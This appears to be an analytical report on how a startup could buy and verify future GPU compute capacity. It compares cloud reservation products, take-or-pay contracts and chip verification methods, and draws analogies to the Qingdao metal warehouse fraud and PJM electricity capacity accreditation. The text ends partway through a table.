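Google has also relaxed its cancellation rules. Under Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*, an earlier guide to booking TPUs (Google's own AI chips), customers could not cancel an approved request and had to pay for the capacity whether or not they used it. Customers can now cancel without charge if the start is more than 30 days away, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least four days away. A customer that books 60 days ahead can therefore cancel for free for about the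 first 30 days. A startup that dropped its plans a week before the start would normally still owe the full price.

Google Cloud's documentation compares three other kinds of reservation that Google sells. An on-demand reservation begins within minutes and lasts until the customer deletes it. A standard future reservation starts on a chosen date, but Google promises only to try to place the machines near one another, and it will probably decline requests for some GPU machines unless the customer has spoken to its sales staff first. For larger or longer needs, Google's staff draw up a "capacity block", which has no fixed limit on length and places the machines together. It is closer to a negotiated contract than to the AWS product of the same name.

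AWS also offers a longer-range product, the future-dated reservation, which customers can make up to 120 days ahead. In June 2026 AWS began letting customers cancel these reservations, sometimes for a charge that it quotes before they confirm (*Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation*, 2026). Customers may not resell them. Under the service terms that ConductAtlas captured in July, AWS may cancel a reservation, or shut down the machines running in it, if it suspects a resale.

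### Take-or-pay contracts

None of these products suits a company that needs tens of thousands of chips for years. AWS limits an organisation to 256 machines in Capacity Blocks on any one date, or 2,048 GPUs if each machine has eight. Large AI developers therefore sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave reported in its March 2025 prospectus that committed contracts, which are typically take-or-pay, made up 96% of its 2024 revenue. Another neocloud, Nebius, signed four contracts averaging more than $1 billion each in one quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

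The largest buyers have already taken much of the future supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS had largely sold out its capacity for 2027 and sold a good part of its capacity for 2028, according to The News International's *Amazon CEO says AWS Cloud capacity sold out through 2027*. He said AWS always keeps some capacity back for on-demand use. In the discussion that followed, users reported trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

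A take-or-pay contract protects the provider from weak demand, because the customer still owes the money if its new model fails or a better chip comes out. It also protects the customer from price rises. When Nebius raised its prices in autumn 2026, the increase did not apply to existing contracts or active scheduled reservations, according to customer notices described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Extends Gains After 5-Day Winning Streak*.

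Late construction is a different risk, because providers often sign these contracts before they have the building or the chips. The customer's duty to pay for a batch of machines generally begins when the provider delivers it. If the data centre is late, the customer has to wait for the machines, and the provider has to wait for that income while it still owes its lenders. The contract may also let the customer leave. In November 2025 IREN, a bitcoin miner that moved into renting out AI chips, disclosed a contract to supply Microsoft worth about $9.7 billion over an average of five years. Microsoft agreed to pay 20% in advance and can end the contract if IREN misses the delivery dates.

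Customers do not always want to use that right. In the same month, CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast because another company was late in building a data centre for it. The affected customer agreed to a later schedule, and CoreWeave said the contract kept its full value. In a shortage, a customer that leaves has to wait behind another provider's existing customers, so the right to leave is mainly useful as a threat. It would be more valuable in a glut, when the customer could use a missed date to leave for cheaper chips elsewhere.

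Providers usually end a reservation because the customer has stopped paying. A five-year commitment from Microsoft is good security for a lender, but a startup that makes the same commitment may be unable to pay if its next funding round fails. Smaller customers therefore pay a large share in advance. Aran Khanna, whose company Archera sells insurance on cloud commitments, said in December that a customer had to commit for two years and pay 25 to 30% up front "just to get access to a B300" (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*).

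Khanna's claim is too broad, since AWS also lists the B300 in Capacity Blocks, which a customer can buy by the day when a window is free. Even if the claim is limited to neoclouds, the terms it describes would exclude most startups. At the $9.70 an hour that Nebius charged for a dedicated B300 from October, 64 chips for two years would cost $10.9 million before any discount, with about $3 million due at the start. Archera's insurance pays for committed capacity that the customer turns out not to need, but it doesn't cover a provider's failure to deliver.

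### A scale of firmness

The table ranks the products by how strongly each commits the provider to supply stated machines on a stated future date, strongest first.

| Rank | Product | What the provider commits to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take-or-pay contract | Stated capacity for years, on agreed delivery dates | The data centre may not exist yet |
| 2 | AWS Capacity Block or Google calendar mode | Machines close together between two fixed dates | The user guides name no payment for late delivery |
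| 3 | AWS future-dated or Google standard future reservation | Machines from a fixed date | Google makes only its best efforts to place them together |
| 4 | On-demand reservation | Machines for as long as the customer pays | The customer cannot book a later date |
| 5 | On-demand rental | Nothing until the machines start | There may be none free |
| 6 | Spot rental | Spare machines until the provider wants them back | AWS gives two minutes' notice |

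The take-or-pay contract ranks first because it is the firmest in law. A large customer can negotiate the delivery dates and the right to leave if the provider misses them. It may not be the most likely to deliver machines next month, though, because a new data centre can be late for reasons the neocloud doesn't control. A Capacity Block starts within eight weeks and uses hardware that AWS already runs. Neither AWS's blocks nor Google's calendar offers start dates in 2028.

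On-demand reservations rank low only because customers cannot use them to secure a later date. Once AWS or Google has granted one, the customer can test the machines, which is better evidence than any promise about next month. But AWS re:Post's *Manage and retire EC2 capacity reservations for electronic design automation workloads* warns that an unused reservation costs as much as running machines. If the startup reserved its 64 chips a month early to be safe, it would roughly double its bill.

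### Where "guaranteed" goes too far

Journalists often describe AWS's Capacity Blocks as guaranteed. ITPro and Techzine both wrote of "guaranteed GPU capacity", and InfoQ wrote that the blocks "guarantee access" to particular machines. AWS itself is more careful, offering "assured access" in a June 2026 announcement and "predictable capacity assurance" in its user guide. Google says that a reservation gives "a very high assurance" that machines will be available. This wording is more candid because it implies some chance of failure, but Google gives no percentage, so a buyer cannot tell whether to expect one failed booking in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

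AWS goes furthest when it describes training as a use for Capacity Blocks and mentions "uninterrupted access" to the machines. In the same guide, it tells customers whose UltraServer develops a fault to keep using it despite the fault or stop work while AWS repairs it. The access is uninterrupted in the sense that AWS will not give the machines to a higher bidder, as it can with spot machines. The capacity is therefore firm in the sense used here, though the machines can still break down.

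The documentation also binds the two sides unequally. In its service terms, AWS (2026) requires customers to comply with the current technical documentation, which rules out cancelling a block. That clause does not oblige AWS to deliver the "assurance" described in the same documentation. Because customers must follow the current version, AWS can also change the rules after they have paid. In July 2026 it appears to have extended the period at the end of an UltraServer block in which it may shut down machines from 30 minutes to 60, according to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas. AWS's guide now gives 60 minutes. Naming a fixed version of the rules, as SF Compute's contracts do, would protect existing bookings from such a change.

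## Testing that the promised hardware is there

The startup can test running machines to check much of what a provider's documents leave open. It has to look for four problems: a different chip sold as an H100, a chip that runs below its rated speed, machines outside the agreed data centre, and machines that other customers are using at the same time. Some of these happen by accident, such as when a badly cooled chip slows down. No single test covers all four problems, and most of the tests require the startup to trust the provider, the tester or the chip's maker.

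### The provider's own records

The easiest evidence to collect is telemetry, the readings that machines send automatically about their own condition. Nvidia offers a free telemetry service called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server reads power use, temperature, errors and the state of the links between chips, then sends the results to Nvidia, which displays them on a web page. The readings help expose throttling, where a chip slows down to limit heat or power. Owners, operators and cloud tenants can all use the service, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service so that it can verify where its chips are. It will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

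If the startup depends on the provider's telemetry, it has to trust the provider, which controls the servers that produce the readings and decides which ones to enrol. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can also check a signed statement from the chip itself, daily or on request, but only for the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The startup would therefore get readings from its H100s without that check.

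Self-reported hardware counts can be badly wrong when owners gain from inflating them. io.net, a company that pools GPUs from many owners, was expected to give out its own cryptocurrency in 2024, and people listed fake machines to try to get a larger share. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, the network had recently reported more than half a million nodes. Tests reduced that to 120,000 "verified" nodes, but cheats had inflated this number too. The company finally counted about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and usable in a cluster.

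Some of the cheats used virtual GPUs, which software presents as physical ones, and others exploited a leak of user IDs to make false machines appear on io.net's public page. At one point about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The figure comes from io.net's chief executive, who had an interest in presenting the company as a victim. Another executive said the network was serving tens of thousands of compute hours a month. That is comparable to the startup's single order of 46,080 GPU-hours, and very little for the number of machines the network listed.

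### Acceptance benchmarks

A benchmark gives a machine a known job and measures how long it takes. Cluster operators run several benchmarks before accepting new machines, and AMD advises its customers to test each server first and then the whole cluster. The cloud provider Crusoe publishes its list of tests. One measures the speed of data between chips in a server, and another measures speed and errors on the network between servers. A third runs all-reduce, a common training operation that combines data from every chip and gives all of them the result. Crusoe then runs real training jobs across several servers before handing over the cluster.

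Operators disagree on how long the tests should last. SF Compute's *Cluster Technical Requirements* asks suppliers for at least 48 hours of burn-in, running the hardware hard so that weak parts fail before a customer arrives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI developer testing each new or repaired server for two to two and a half hours. For the startup's 64 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, 48 hours of testing would cost $9,216 and two and a half hours would cost $480.

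*Guard* (2026), a paper on finding slow machines in large training clusters, describes "grey nodes", servers that pass the usual checks but lag behind the others under sustained load. Burn-in programs mostly test arithmetic and put too little load on memory bandwidth and the links between chips, while communication tests often run for only a few seconds in ideal conditions. The paper recommends a longer end-to-end performance test before a suspect server returns to work.

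A fair pass mark is also hard to set because genuine chips of the same model perform differently. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing differences affect how fast each chip can run and how much power it wastes. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured most of the GPUs in several large clusters and found that performance varied by 8% on average, and by up to 22%, among GPUs of the same model. *PRISM* (2025) reports differences of 1.6% to 14% in matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, across more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production. Even a single chip varied by up to 6.5% when the researchers ran the same small tests on it 1,000 times.

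A strict pass mark would therefore reject some genuine chips, and a loose one would let a seller slow every chip by a few percent without being caught. The startup should worry most about the slowest chip. Sinha and colleagues found outliers 1.5 times slower than the typical chip. If one of these were among the 64 and the others had to wait for it at every step, the startup would get 30,720 GPU-hours of work from the month instead of 46,080. At $3 an hour, that would waste $46,080. Running a benchmark on all 64 chips and comparing each with the median would find that chip, but testing only a sample might not.

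Benchmarks can also show that others are using a machine, but only during the test. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025), on running AI jobs on supercomputers, proposes quick checks for hot chips, low free memory and a congested network just before each job starts, so that the job can leave out the servers that fail. This works well against accidents, but a provider that wants to cheat could move its other customers off the machine when it expects a test and bring them back afterwards.

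The tester also needs to be independent. Compute Exchange's *AI is Still Killing Innovation* (2025), a slide deck from a marketplace for compute, promises buyers a baseline performance "guaranteed by SiliconMark", a benchmark from Silicon Data. The slides present Silicon Data as part of the same venture and the exchange as a neutral arbiter of disputes. They also say that providers pay the exchange a commission, which gives it a reason to keep providers happy.

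### Attestation by the chip

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's maker. The chip contains a secret key, and a certificate from Nvidia confirms that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives the steps for Hopper chips such as the H100. The customer's software generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and requests a report. The nonce prevents a provider from reusing an old report. The chip returns signed measurements of its software. The customer's software then checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result shows whether the nonce and the measurements match and which software versions are running.

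According to Nvidia, a tenant can run the whole procedure with one command from inside a confidential virtual machine, which keeps its contents hidden from the provider. The startup can therefore attest its H100s if the provider offers such machines. A tenant who uses an outside verifier must still trust Nvidia. Intel, for example, sells a verification service that forwards the evidence about an Nvidia chip to Nvidia's own server and issues no result if that server is unavailable.

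Attestation is the best test for a relabelled chip, because a seller cannot sign as an H100 without an H100's key. It is weak against the other problems, since a genuine chip with the correct software can still run hot, and its signature does not prove where it is. Nvidia estimates location separately, from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

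Someone with possession of the chip might also steal its key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design this system to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams could extract keys. A neocloud is unlikely to do this over a $138,240 rental, but a smuggler with thousands of banned chips might. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that would sign claims about how the chip is used.

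### Tests that any tenant can run

Many rented machines do not let the customer use attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a test for them that needs only the ability to run programs on the GPU. Alpay and Alpay tried it in June on five rented GPUs, none of which was an H100.

The test program first maps the delays inside the chip. A GPU contains many small computing units, 132 in an H200, and the time a unit needs to read from memory depends on the route the data takes across the chip. The program puts one task on every unit and makes the tasks take turns so that they do not disturb one another. Each task performs a chain of reads, each of which must finish before the next can start, and counts the clock cycles they take. The results form a table with a row for each unit and a column for each place in memory, and the pattern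 in this table serves as the chip's fingerprint.

The program then condenses millions of timings into a summary and calculates hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data they are calculated from. The certificate contains hashes of the program, its settings, the summary and the raw data, along with the rule for deciding whether the chip passes. A verifier can apply the rule to the summary and check the hashes without a GPU.

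The hashes prove that the evidence hasn't changed since the certificate was made, but not that it came from the machine. A tenant who wanted a refund could invent a table of timings and hash that instead. Unlike Nvidia's attestation, the certificate includes no random challenge to force a fresh measurement. If the startup and its provider disagreed, a neutral tester would have to run the program on the machine.

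Alpay and Alpay claim the certificate shows that the customer still has the same machine, that the chip is of the right class, and that it is roughly where the provider says.

**The same machine.** The fingerprint was very steady over six hours of full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer chip, with the typical reading varying by 0.09 clock cycles out of about 350. The test also distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000, assigning all 358 of their computing units to the correct chip. However, counting the units would also have distinguished them, because the two products have 170 and 188. The experiment did not include two chips of the same model, so it doesn't show whether the fingerprint could detect a swap between two H100s. Such a swap matters even if both chips are equally fast, because an acceptance test of one doesn't reveal the condition of the other.

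Tee and Happel tested whether they could tell apart chips of the same model, using 24 rented H200s. Their program makes a chip's computing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. The verifier sends a seed, a number that changes the details of the race, so a provider cannot reuse a recorded answer. For each seed, they ran the program eight times on each chip as a reference. One further run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two further runs identified it every time.

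Even 98.8% accuracy is too low for a large cluster. If each of the startup's 64 chips had a 1.2% chance of a wrong match, an honest provider's chips would all match correctly on the first attempt less than half the time. Running the test twice per chip would help, at about three seconds per run. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature, or that it stays unique among thousands of chips.

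Alpay and Alpay's program identifies the type of chip by reading directly from 64 places across the main memory, bypassing the faster memory that normally hides differences in distance. The readings divide the computing units into groups that depend on the chip's design.

| Chip | Computing units | Layout the test found | Extra delay between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One undivided memory system | None |
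| H200 | 132 | Two halves with 66 units each | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two joined dies with 74 units each | 30 cycles |

This test would detect a provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100, but it might miss one that billed for an H200 and supplied an H100, because those two chips share a die and so probably have the same layout. The customer could detect that substitution by filling the memory, which is much larger on an H200.

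*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes another way to identify the type of chip, based on how it rounds numbers. The same calculation can give slightly different last digits on different types of GPU. The proposed test turns these differences into a key and uses it to scramble a challenge that fills the chip's memory. A seller that sent the challenge to another type of chip would get the wrong answer.

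**Rough location.** Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, which sets a limit on distance:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second

If a server at a known place gets a reply from the rented machine in 0.79 milliseconds, the machine is at most 79 km away. Each server's timing gives a circle around that server, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap. Using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, Alpay and Alpay placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. They discarded one of the 169 replies because its timing was physically impossible for the device's registered location. The method depends heavily on having devices nearby. In another test, of a machine in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik.

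A provider can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the machine answering is nearby, though a slow one may also come from a nearby machine. A dishonest provider could still relay messages through a machine at the claimed site. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this, because a substitute GPU at that site would have a different map of delays. But the B200's round-trip times came from a network port on the host, not the GPU, so an ordinary server at the claimed site could presumably answer the timing messages and pass the customer's programs to a GPU in another country.

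Tee and Happel's proposal links the two by timing the reply that contains the fingerprint. But the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, and a 1% variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a distance of 2,900 km. The computation would have to be faster or take a very consistent time before this method could show even which country a chip was in.

Alpay and Alpay did not study machines shared with other customers. They also acknowledge that the test cannot prove that a chip's built-in software is genuine, and that a provider can refuse to let the test run.

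### D-PIN's scheduled checks

A tenant usually tests a machine once or twice, but D-PIN, the Shanghai company with its own compute unit, plans to test every server on its network continuously. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes three layers of checks, covering computation, bandwidth and location.

| Check | What the server has to do | Pass mark | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
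| Quick computation | Multiply matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers | Correct answer before a deadline | 5 minutes |
| Heavier computation | Classify images with a small neural network | Correct answer before a deadline | 1 hour |
| Training | Train a four-layer model for ten steps | Correct answer before a deadline | 1 day |
| Bandwidth | Handle test traffic from several sources | At least 90% of the declared speed | 6 hours |
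| Location | Respond to timing tests, with nearby Wi-Fi signals and secure hardware as further evidence | Within 50 km of the declared place, with a matching fingerprint | 15 minutes |

A committee of verifiers generates each computing challenge no more than a second before sending it, so a server cannot prepare the answer. The network picks at least five verifiers at random for each committee, and no more than 40% of them may be in one place. D-PIN's August trial had ten servers at a single site. By D-PIN's formula, a network that size should have seven verifiers, who would have to come from at least four places, so the trial site could not have supplied a proper committee on its own.

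The checks use only 0.51% of capacity in total, slightly above the company's stated limit of 0.5%. Over the startup's month, that would be 235 GPU-hours, worth about $705.

The quick check may be too easy to show much about a chip's speed or memory. Multiplying two matrices of that size takes about 137 billion operations, which an H100 could finish in 0.14 milliseconds at its rated speed. A chip ten times slower would need 1.4 milliseconds, and a deadline that allows for ordinary network delays would hardly distinguish the two. The matrices also need only about 100 MB of memory, so passing the check doesn't show that a chip has 80 GB. Repeating the multiplication thousands of times would test speed much better. D-PIN's budget of about 0.9 seconds per check allows for this, but its list of checks doesn't specify a number of repetitions or a deadline.

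The bandwidth check is closer to what the startup needs, since it measures data moving between machines, but its 90% pass mark lets a seller overstate the speed by up to 11%. The location check could not tell apart two data centres in the same city, and none of the layers tests whether other customers are using the machine. How well the schedule deters cheating also depends on the penalty for failing.

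### What the startup could test on delivery

On the day the cluster arrives, the startup could run several of these tests, because each catches a problem that the others miss. A determined seller could still get around most of them.

| Problem | Test | What might still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| A different chip | Attestation, or a test of memory size and layout if attestation is unavailable | A similar chip, where there is no attestation |
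| A slow chip | A sustained benchmark on all 64 chips | A slowdown of a few percent on every chip |
| Scattered chips | All-reduce across the full cluster, with large and small messages | A network that slows down later, when it is busier |
| A false location | Round-trip times from several nearby servers | A relay at the claimed site, or another building in the same city |
| Other customers | Filling the memory, and repeating speed tests without warning | Customers whom the provider moves away during the tests |

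An independent tester should choose when to run the tests and keep the raw results. A provider running its own tests could pick its best servers or wait until demand is low, and it could dispute the results if the startup ran the tests alone. The two sides also need to agree beforehand on the test programs and pass marks, because chips normally vary enough that almost any result could be disputed.

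None of this helps much when the startup buys a certificate in December for chips it will use in March. An inspector can establish in December that 64 H100s exist, work well and are in the right city, but not that the issuer will still have them free in March. If the fingerprints stay stable, a second test in March could confirm that the startup is getting the same chips, but by then it already needs them. Attestation has the same limit, because the chip signs a statement about its software and has no record of the provider's bookings.

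## Checking that capacity will be free on the day

Suppose the startup's issuer owns 1,000 H100s. It has 800 running and is keeping the other 200 for a hall it has not finished building. In December it sells the startup a certificate for 64 chips in March. The promise can fail because the hall is late or has no power, because the issuer has promised the same chips to someone else, or because it has sold more capacity than it has and expects some buyers not to turn up. To rule out these failures, the startup needs evidence about buildings, contracts and other customers.

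### Late buildings and missing power

Announced opening dates are poor evidence that capacity will be ready on time. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), from the research firm Sightline Climate, counted at least 16 gigawatts (GW) of large data centres due to open in 2026. In February, only about 5 GW of this was under construction. The rest showed no visible progress, although a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Because 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed, Wang thought that 30% to 50% of the 2026 total might be late. The industry was still on track for a record year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

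Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject the estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, arguing that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival forecast, but a later result supports them. SemiAnalysis had forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, and CoreWeave passed that figure by the end of September (CoreWeave, 2026). Neither firm treats an announcement as proof of capacity. They disagree mainly about which projects to count, since SemiAnalysis never expected most of the projects that had only been announced to open in 2026.

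Knuhtsen and colleagues offer a better test. They consider a project past its riskiest stage when the developer has secured at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a power supply and permits. Equipment orders matter too, because most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive and makers want deposits. A verifier can ask for the grid agreement, permits and deposit receipts, and can follow construction by satellite, as the International Energy Agency does for 93 large AI sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

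Satellite images revealed a delay at a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne was building for Nebius. In March 2025 the plan was to have 25 megawatts (MW) by July and 100 MW by the end of the year. In September an executive said the first 50 MW building was about to open. An image from 15 December showed workers still installing the chillers for half of that building, so only about 25 MW was running. A verifier relying on the March plan would have credited the site with four times the power it had.

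At Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus meant for Oracle, the warning of a delay came from public filings. In June 2026 Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. The site depended on a gas pipeline that had just lost its chance of fast-track approval, and SemiAnalysis moved its own delivery forecast to 2029. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, which claims that events beyond a company's control excuse a delay. SemiAnalysis chose which cases to publicise, so these two don't show how often its method fails.

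Buyers of a one-month certificate can apply a strict rule and count a chip only when its hall has power and the chip has passed its tests. Under this rule, the issuer's 200 waiting chips do not count. Buyers cannot apply the rule to the multi-year contracts that finance new buildings.

### The same chips promised twice

Double selling is a familiar problem for metal traders. A trader often buys metal without seeing it and holds a warehouse receipt, a document stating that a particular lot is stored for the holder. The trader can sell the receipt or borrow against it. Exchanges such as the London Metal Exchange accept metal only in warehouses they have approved, because a receipt is worthless if the warehouse has miscounted.

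In 2014, banks discovered that metal at the Chinese port of Qingdao had been pledged more than once. Decheng Mining, a private trader, had used three duplicate sets of storage certificates to pledge one stockpile, and reportedly raised more than $435 million in loans, according to DC World News (2014). Borrowing against metal is legal in China, but repeatedly pledging the full value of a cargo is fraud and can leave several lenders with claims on the same metal, according to AJOT's *China port fraud probe prompted by corruption inquiry*. The port operator said the case involved about 300,000 tonnes of alumina, 20,000 tonnes of copper and up to 80,000 tonnes of aluminium, AJOT reported. Chen Jihong, whose company owned Decheng, was later sentenced to 23 years in prison. He had used the same cargoes to obtain credit from 13 banks, according to DC World News.

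A bank's inspector could have found real metal at the port but could not have seen how many other lenders held a receipt for it. The port's warehouses were less well regulated than others in China, according to IBTimes UK's *China's Banks Have $3.2bn Exposure to Qingdao Fraud Probe Companies*. Lincoln Daily News reported that investigators looked into whether Decheng had obtained its extra receipts because an affiliate managed logistics in part of the port. If so, the borrower had influence over the count. When the news broke, at least two trading houses rushed to move metal out, and a court could not secure more than 100,000 tonnes of alumina for CITIC Resources, one of the claimants.

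The trade then added security features to its receipts, but another fraud followed, involving nickel receipts from the warehouse company Access World, according to Metal Bulletin's *The biggest warehouse frauds of recent times*. Security features make receipts harder to forge, but they don't show a lender how many other claims exist.

Qingdao's lenders could at least make competing claims to the metal. Two holders of the same compute would be worse off, because once one of them has used a GPU-hour, the other has nothing to recover.

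The usual remedy is a single registry that lists every certificate, the chips and dates it covers, and its current holder. The issuer would enter the identity of each chip, and the registry's operator would refuse a second certificate for the same chips in the same period. When the startup took delivery, the operator would cancel its certificate so that nobody could use it again.

*Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (2026) describes a similar scheme for shared data, in which each token entitles its holder to run an approved program once on a pool of data. Holders can resell tokens, but using one destroys it, so the program can run only as many times as the pool's creator chose at the start. A sealed part of the processor enforces these rules even if the machine's operator wants to break them.

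A registry of GPU certificates would lack that seal, because the issuer could rent out the startup's chips again under an ordinary contract and never register it. To prevent this, either the registry must cover everything the issuer sells or the chips need a lock that shuts out unregistered customers. The H100s now for rent have no such lock.

### Selling more than the seller has

An issuer can oversell as a deliberate policy, without forging anything. *Overcommitment in Cloud Services* (2017) compares cloud companies with airlines, which sell more tickets than they have seats because some passengers don't turn up. Overselling works best for a seller with many small customers. Suppose each buyer has a 10% chance of not turning up, independently of the others. An airline that sells 210 tickets for 200 seats will turn someone away on well under 1% of flights. If a compute issuer has room for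 seven 64-chip clusters and sells eight certificates, all eight holders will turn up 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and one of them will get nothing.

Buyers also do not act independently. They abandon fewer bookings when chips are scarce, so an oversold issuer fails in the months when replacements are hardest to find. Resale removes most of the remaining no-shows, because a startup that changes its plans will sell its certificate to someone who intends to use it.

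An issuer can honestly earn money from idle chips by renting them as spot machines and reclaiming them before the certificate starts. A verifier should count chips on spot rental as free and chips under a firm contract as taken.

To detect overselling, the verifier needs the issuer's total commitments for each hour, by chip model and site. One check is to compare the hours billed with the most the hardware could have delivered. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* sets such a ceiling for D-PIN's sellers. The ten servers in its trial, rated at 59.5 units, could have delivered at most 42,840 unit-hours in a 720-hour month, and the company billed 33,000. This check would catch billing above the ceiling, but only afterwards. It would also miss a seller who charged two customers for the same machine, as long as the extra billing fit within the remaining 9,840 unit-hours.

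Providers' published figures are of little use for checking whether capacity will be free on a given day. CoreWeave, for example, reported its running power, more than 4.6 GW under contract, and about $132.5 billion of expected revenue from customers, subject to delivery. A buyer cannot work out from these figures how many H100s CoreWeave owes customers in March or how many it will have.

### How electricity grids buy future capacity

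Electricity grids buy a similar promise from power plants and check it far more thoroughly. The grid needs some plants on only a few very hot or cold days a year. To cover their costs from electricity sales alone, those plants would have to charge extremely high prices on those days, which price caps often prevent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Capacity Accreditation* that capacity markets exist because of this "missing money". These markets pay plants to be available in a future year, in addition to what they earn from electricity.

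PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, buys capacity by auction, normally more than three years ahead. It estimates peak demand, adds a reserve and looks for the cheapest set of offers that meets the total. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a price of $325 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2028, the highest the rules allowed. PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its target. It wanted a reserve of 20%, enough to limit shortages to about one day in ten years, and got 14.7%. Accreditation can reveal a shortage in advance, but filling it still requires new plants.

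PJM guards against double selling by subtracting what owners have already committed. It started with 202,288 MW of eligible capacity and subtracted 2,334 MW, mostly for sale outside the region; 13,766 MW that utilities had set aside for their own customers; and 6,203 MW that owners did not offer, often with permission. That left 179,986 MW, of which PJM let owners sell only 139,595 MW.

### How a plant's output is marked down

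The reduction comes from accreditation. The American Public Power Association describes accredited capacity as a plant's maximum output, adjusted for how reliably it is expected to perform when the grid is under most strain. PJM used to base this adjustment on each conventional plant's outage rate, so a 100 MW plant that was unavailable 10% of the time when the grid needed it could sell 90 MW.

This method works if plants break down independently, because others can cover for the one that fails. But extreme cold can raise demand and stop many gas plants on the same night. Since the 2025/26 year, PJM has used a measure called effective load carrying capability, which is the extra demand the grid could serve with the same reliability if the plant were added. To calculate it, PJM combines 31 years of weather, 13 patterns of demand and 100 variations in plant performance into 40,300 simulated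 years, according to Graf's *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*. PJM gives most types of plant a shared rating, then adjusts it for each plant's own record.

The ratings below come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

| Type of plant | Rating for 2028/29 | Rating for 2029/30 |
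|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 79% | 76% |
| Gas turbine | 67% | 59% |
| Four-hour storage | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Fixed solar panels | 7% | 6% |

A plant's earnings depend on its rating. At $325 a day per rated megawatt, a 100 MW gas turbine rated at 67% would earn about $7.9 million a year, and a nuclear plant of the same size about $11.4 million. The turbine's lower rating the following year would leave its owner with 12% less to sell, even if the turbine hadn't changed. Higher ratings can also add supply on paper. The 2028/29 auction secured 3,733 MW more than the one before, but only about 525 MW of its total came from new or upgraded plants, and much of the increase came from higher ratings, according to Power Magazine.

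PJM also tests whether plants can reach the output they claim. Under PJM's draft manual (2021), owners had to confirm summer and winter output every year but could use readings from normal operation instead of a test. Power Magazine reports that most plants that sell capacity must now run the test in both seasons.

The rating method is still disputed. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of accounting for the weather, using five years of data from the Texas grid. They found that methods based on a single past year or on averages led planners to build the wrong mix of plants and made shortages worse, and they recommend planning for many possible kinds of weather at once.

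### Accrediting a provider with 1,000 chips

A verifier could apply the same steps to the startup's issuer. Suppose the issuer has already promised an AI lab 320 chips under a contract that covers March, and on average 4% of its servers are out for repair. Its 800 running chips are in 100 servers of eight chips each, so the lab needs 40 servers and each 64-chip certificate needs eight servers.

If the verifier used only the average, it would expect 96 working servers. After the lab's 40, the other 56 would be enough for exactly seven certificates. But although four servers are broken on average, there are often five or more. If servers fail independently, the issuer would have about a 37% chance of being short at any given moment. With six certificates, it would have 12 spare servers, and the chance would fall to about 0.02%.

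| Step | Chips removed | Chips left |
|---|---|---|
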